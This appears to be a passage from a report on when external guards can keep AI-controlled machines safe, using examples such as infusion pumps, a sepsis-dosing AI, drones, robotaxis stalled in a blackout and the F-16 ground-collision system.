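Stopping can also cause harm when a whole fleet does it, even if it is safe for a single machine. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, and stalled Waymo cars blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they can ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said these requests overwhelmed its ability to answer (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)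 raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars during an earthquake or fire. A safe stop, a backup controller and a call to a person each work only under certain conditions, which designers have to check separately.

Output checking is effective when commands cannot bypass the check. Hospitals offer good evidence on this condition, although the commands there come from people. A smart infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, compares each programmed dose with limits in a drug library. Nurses can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, examined 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá during 2023. The pumps blocked 5,589 attempts to exceed a hard limit. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and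 someone tried to enter 280.

But staff ran 34% of the infusions in a basic mode, in which the pump does not know which drug it is delivering and cannot apply that drug's limits. Even a guard that catches every extreme dose it checks cannot protect these infusions. Staff sometimes bypass a guard because its drug library is incomplete. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that staff used basic mode for 11% to 16% of infusions, and that the library lacked many of the fluids they needed.

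Output checking is more effective when it rarely blocks legitimate work, because a guard that gets in the way gives people a reason to disable it. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a survey by Germany's accident insurers of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% permanently. Workers most often did so while finding and clearing faults, when a fitter may need to watch the machine move with its gate open. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypass at a company they worked for or supervised. These are estimates from volunteers, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that a guard needs a safe mode for repairs as well as for production.

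### Controls outside and inside the model

The University of York's 2024 white paper on guardrails distinguishes controls on observable behaviour from controls inside the model. A guard is a control on observable behaviour because it checks what the AI does. Controls inside the model change how the AI makes decisions, for example by penalising certain choices during training.

York's example of the first kind is a limit that keeps a drone from stalling. A winged drone stalls when its wings can no longer produce enough lift, usually because it is flying too slowly. Suppose a drone stalls at 12 metres per second in straight, level flight. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wings have to produce twice as much lift, which raises the stalling speed by a factor of √2, to about 17 metres per second. A guard can detect the danger before the stall begins by measuring speed and bank angle with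 ordinary instruments. It can then refuse a command that would bring the drone too close to the limit, and recover by levelling the wings and adding power.

Output checking is less effective for an AI that recommends drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. A guard can block an absurd dose, but the harm from a plausible wrong dose appears too late for the guard to help.

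Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained such an AI on American hospital records. They compared its recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, with the doses that 2,160 patients had received. The AI chose each dose from the patient's current condition, ignoring how much the dose changed from the previous one. For 35% of patients, it jumped at least once between no drug and the highest dose level in a single step. Doctors had done so for 2.6%. The vasopressor noradrenaline acts within minutes, so a sudden increase can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a sudden drop can make blood pressure collapse.

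The researchers then gave the AI information about the change in dose and penalised large jumps during training. This internal control cut the share of patients with a maximum jump to 7.9%, a large improvement but still three times the doctors' rate. A rate limit outside the model could have blocked all of those jumps, because they are visible in the sequence of doses. It would also have blocked the same jumps by doctors, some of which the patients may have needed.

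Smaller errors are harder to catch from outside. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested infusion pumps with limits set 10% above the highest usual doses of four drugs for newborn babies. They entered deliberate errors for imaginary patients:

| Error | Errors that triggered an alert |
|---|---|
| Ten times the right rate | 32 of 32 |
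| Two or five times the right rate | 38 of 64 |
| One drug's rate entered for another drug | 24 of 98 |

Usual doses of the painkiller fentanyl ranged from 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the limit was 2.2. A baby who needed 0.5 could receive four times as much without an alert, because that would be a normal dose for another baby.

A guard could do better if it also checked the patient's condition. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four dangerous decisions for a system called the AI Clinician:

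- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) are both low
- giving the maximum amount of fluid to a patient who already has too much.

All four use quantities that hospitals record, so a guard could check for them. The researchers instead penalized them during training. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors had made one of these dangerous decisions 21,489 times. The original AI would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, a reduction of only about 6%.

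A guard enforcing the same rules would have blocked all 18,929, but some of those blocks would have been wrong, because experts disagree on exact thresholds and some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. Two of the rules concern giving too little treatment. A guard that rejects "no treatment" has to choose a treatment itself, and it has no dose known to be safe for everyone.

Most possible errors fall between these extremes. As the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* acknowledges, the ideal dose for a patient may be unknown even when certain doses are clearly harmful. The original AI Clinician learned from whether patients were alive after 90 days. A doctor can see a change in blood pressure much sooner, but a guard cannot wait 90 days to check whether a moderate dose was right.

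### Ranking the safeguards

Workplace safety has a standard five-level ranking of controls, with the most effective first:

1. Remove the hazard.
2. Replace it with something less dangerous.
3. Separate people from it with a barrier or an automatic device.
4. Change how people work, through training, procedures and supervision.
5. Give people protective equipment.

Bloomfield and Rushby use fire to illustrate the top of such a ranking. Engineers first try to remove fuel and sources of ignition. If they have to install a fire suppression system instead, they must also deal with the hazards that arise when it fails. A guard belongs at the third level of this ranking and a supervisor at the fourth.

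The scale has no obvious place for a penalty in an AI's training. York's own ranking of AI safeguards puts human control above controls inside the model, but the team doubts this order. The doubt seems justified, because the right order depends on whether the person can act in time. A doctor with time to question a recommended dose may know something about the patient that the AI does not, and can catch errors that remain after retraining. A person with half a second to stop a robot arm adds almost nothing, whereas better training would at least make the arm's dangerous movements less common.

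### Applying the tests to six machines

The table applies the six tests to the main hazards of each machine. "Partly" means the answer is yes for some of those hazards or under some conditions.

| Machine | Measurable hazard | Measured without AI | Shows in time | Safe fallback | No way round | Left on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofenced drone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Effective at keeping it inside |
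| Fenced factory arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Effective unless someone bypasses the gate |
| Water dosing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Effective with an independent measurement |
| Sepsis drugs | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Catches extreme doses only |
| City self-driving car | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Prevents some collisions |
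| Household robot | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Limits force and speed, misses most misuse |

The answers in the "no way round" column assume that engineers have left no second route to the machine's motors or pumps.

Output checking works well for the drone because its only hazard is crossing a boundary marked on a map. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second, takes a second to respond and can slow down at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 15 + 15²/(2 × 3), or 52.5 metres, to stop. The guard can start braking 60 metres from the boundary, which leaves a 7.5 metre margin for wind.

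The factory arm avoids the difficult problem of recognising people because a fence keeps them out and a switch on the gate stops the arm if someone opens it. Any movement is acceptable while nobody is inside the fence, so the guard does not need to distinguish dangerous movements from safe ones. It is weakest on the last test, because respondents to the German survey reported interlocked gates and similar movable guards as bypassed more often than any other safeguard.

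Output checking works for chlorine dosing in water mainly because the process is slow and chlorine is easy to measure. The guard needs its own sensor or a running total of the chlorine added, in case the AI controller's sensor gets stuck on one reading. Switching off the dosing pumps is safe only for a while, because the chlorine already in the water breaks down. Someone has to restore dosing before the water loses its protection against germs.

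Sepsis treatment is harder to guard than the water plant, even though it has good instruments and conventional pumps. Engineers know what the chlorine concentration should be, but doctors often do not know the right dose for a patient. Stopping the drug is also dangerous. A guard is still worth having for extreme doses and sudden jumps, but a doctor has to judge the rest.

The city car is rated "partly" almost everywhere because it faces so many kinds of hazard. At moderate speed, radar and brakes can handle a stationary vehicle ahead. A closed lane or a child behind a parked van is much harder to handle, and stopping can block an ambulance.

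Conventional software can cap the speed and force of the household robot's arms, which prevents many serious injuries, but it cannot easily tell whether the robot is putting a tablet in the right person's pillbox. Stopping is usually safe for a small robot on wheels, but not for one helping someone out of a bath. If the household robot's guard bans it from every room with a person in it, the owner will probably turn the guard off.

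### Changing the task so that a guard can work

If a machine fails a test, its designer can sometimes change the task instead of the guard. For example, a designer could give Bloomfield and Rushby's driverless shuttle bus its own track. The main things to check would then be whether the track ahead is free and how fast the bus is going, and conventional signalling can check both.

Railways have used this approach for decades. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) attributes the success of London's driverless Docklands Light Railway partly to its controlled surroundings, with barriers that keep people off the tracks and signals that control the trains. The AI-driven shuttle would get the same benefit, but it would be much less useful than a road vehicle because it could not stop at a passenger's door, take a new route when demand changes or drive around a broken-down bus. The city would also have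 to find land for the track and pay for it.

Smaller changes can help too. Slowing the warehouse robot from 1.2 to 0.6 metres per second reduces the clear floor it needs from 0.95 to 0.46 metres, so it passes its check in more places, but each trip takes twice as long. A hospital could let an AI adjust a vasopressor only in small steps around a dose that a doctor has chosen. This would prevent sudden jumps in the dose, but the AI could not respond fully if a patient's blood pressure was collapsing and would have to call the doctor.

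These changes belong at the top of the workplace ranking because they remove a hazard instead of trying to catch it. They make sense when the lost ability matters little. A shuttle between two airport terminals hardly needs to leave its route, but a taxi has to go where its passengers ask.

### Is AI most useful where guards work least?

One objection is that these conditions describe the places where people need capable AI least. Factories used fenced robots long before modern AI, and a conventional program can dose chlorine. Companies want AI for crowded streets, hospital wards and homes because nobody can write down everything that matters there. Melonee Wise, a robotics executive, makes a related point in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. Mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, but humanoids are useful because they can touch things, so a rule against touching would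 defeat their purpose.

The objection is right about many hazards, but a difficult task can include hazards that are easy to define. Flying a fighter in combat is very hard to describe in rules, but it is much easier to write a rule for avoiding the ground. The Auto GCAS software that takes over from F-16 pilots guards only against hitting the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the software with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* states that F-16s have had no crash of this kind in the more than eight years since the system was installed. Both sources have an interest in the technology, since Lockheed Martin makes the system and the VAIL Project is building similar software, but rescues of this kind are unusually easy to recognise.

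The guard does not transfer easily to every aircraft, however. A fighter has enough power to escape almost any slope by levelling its wings and climbing. Slower aircraft cannot climb as well, so their fallback takes more work, even though the hazard is just as measurable. The FAA project gives them at least three escapes: straight ahead, left or right.

Even a guard that misses most kinds of error can prevent serious harm. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a two-year study in an adult intensive care unit that credited smart pumps with preventing 1,136 errors, of which 74 were among the most severe. Those pumps could not detect a drug given to the wrong patient, or a normal dose that was wrong for the patient receiving it. They were still worth installing because they caught misplaced decimal points, which are common and can be fatal.

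Designers should nevertheless be honest about how much a partial guard leaves out. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes a simple measure:

coverage = critical hazards with an independent barrier / all critical hazards

An independent barrier is one that works without the AI controller, such as a mechanical stop or a separately enforced speed limit. If a household robot has 20 critical hazards and eight have such a barrier, coverage is 40%. Coverage counts every hazard equally, so it can overstate or understate how much harm the barriers prevent. If the barriers catch nine cases in ten, they prevent 63% of the expected harm when those eight hazards would have caused 70% of it, but only 9% when those hazards would have caused 10%.

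A calculation of a guard's coverage includes only the hazards that somebody has listed. A household robot will meet unlisted hazards too, so the calculation will overstate how much the guard covers. A partial guard therefore justifies deploying a machine only if the harm it fails to prevent is acceptable. If a company uses the guard to justify running the robot faster or around small children, this can add more risk than the guard removes.
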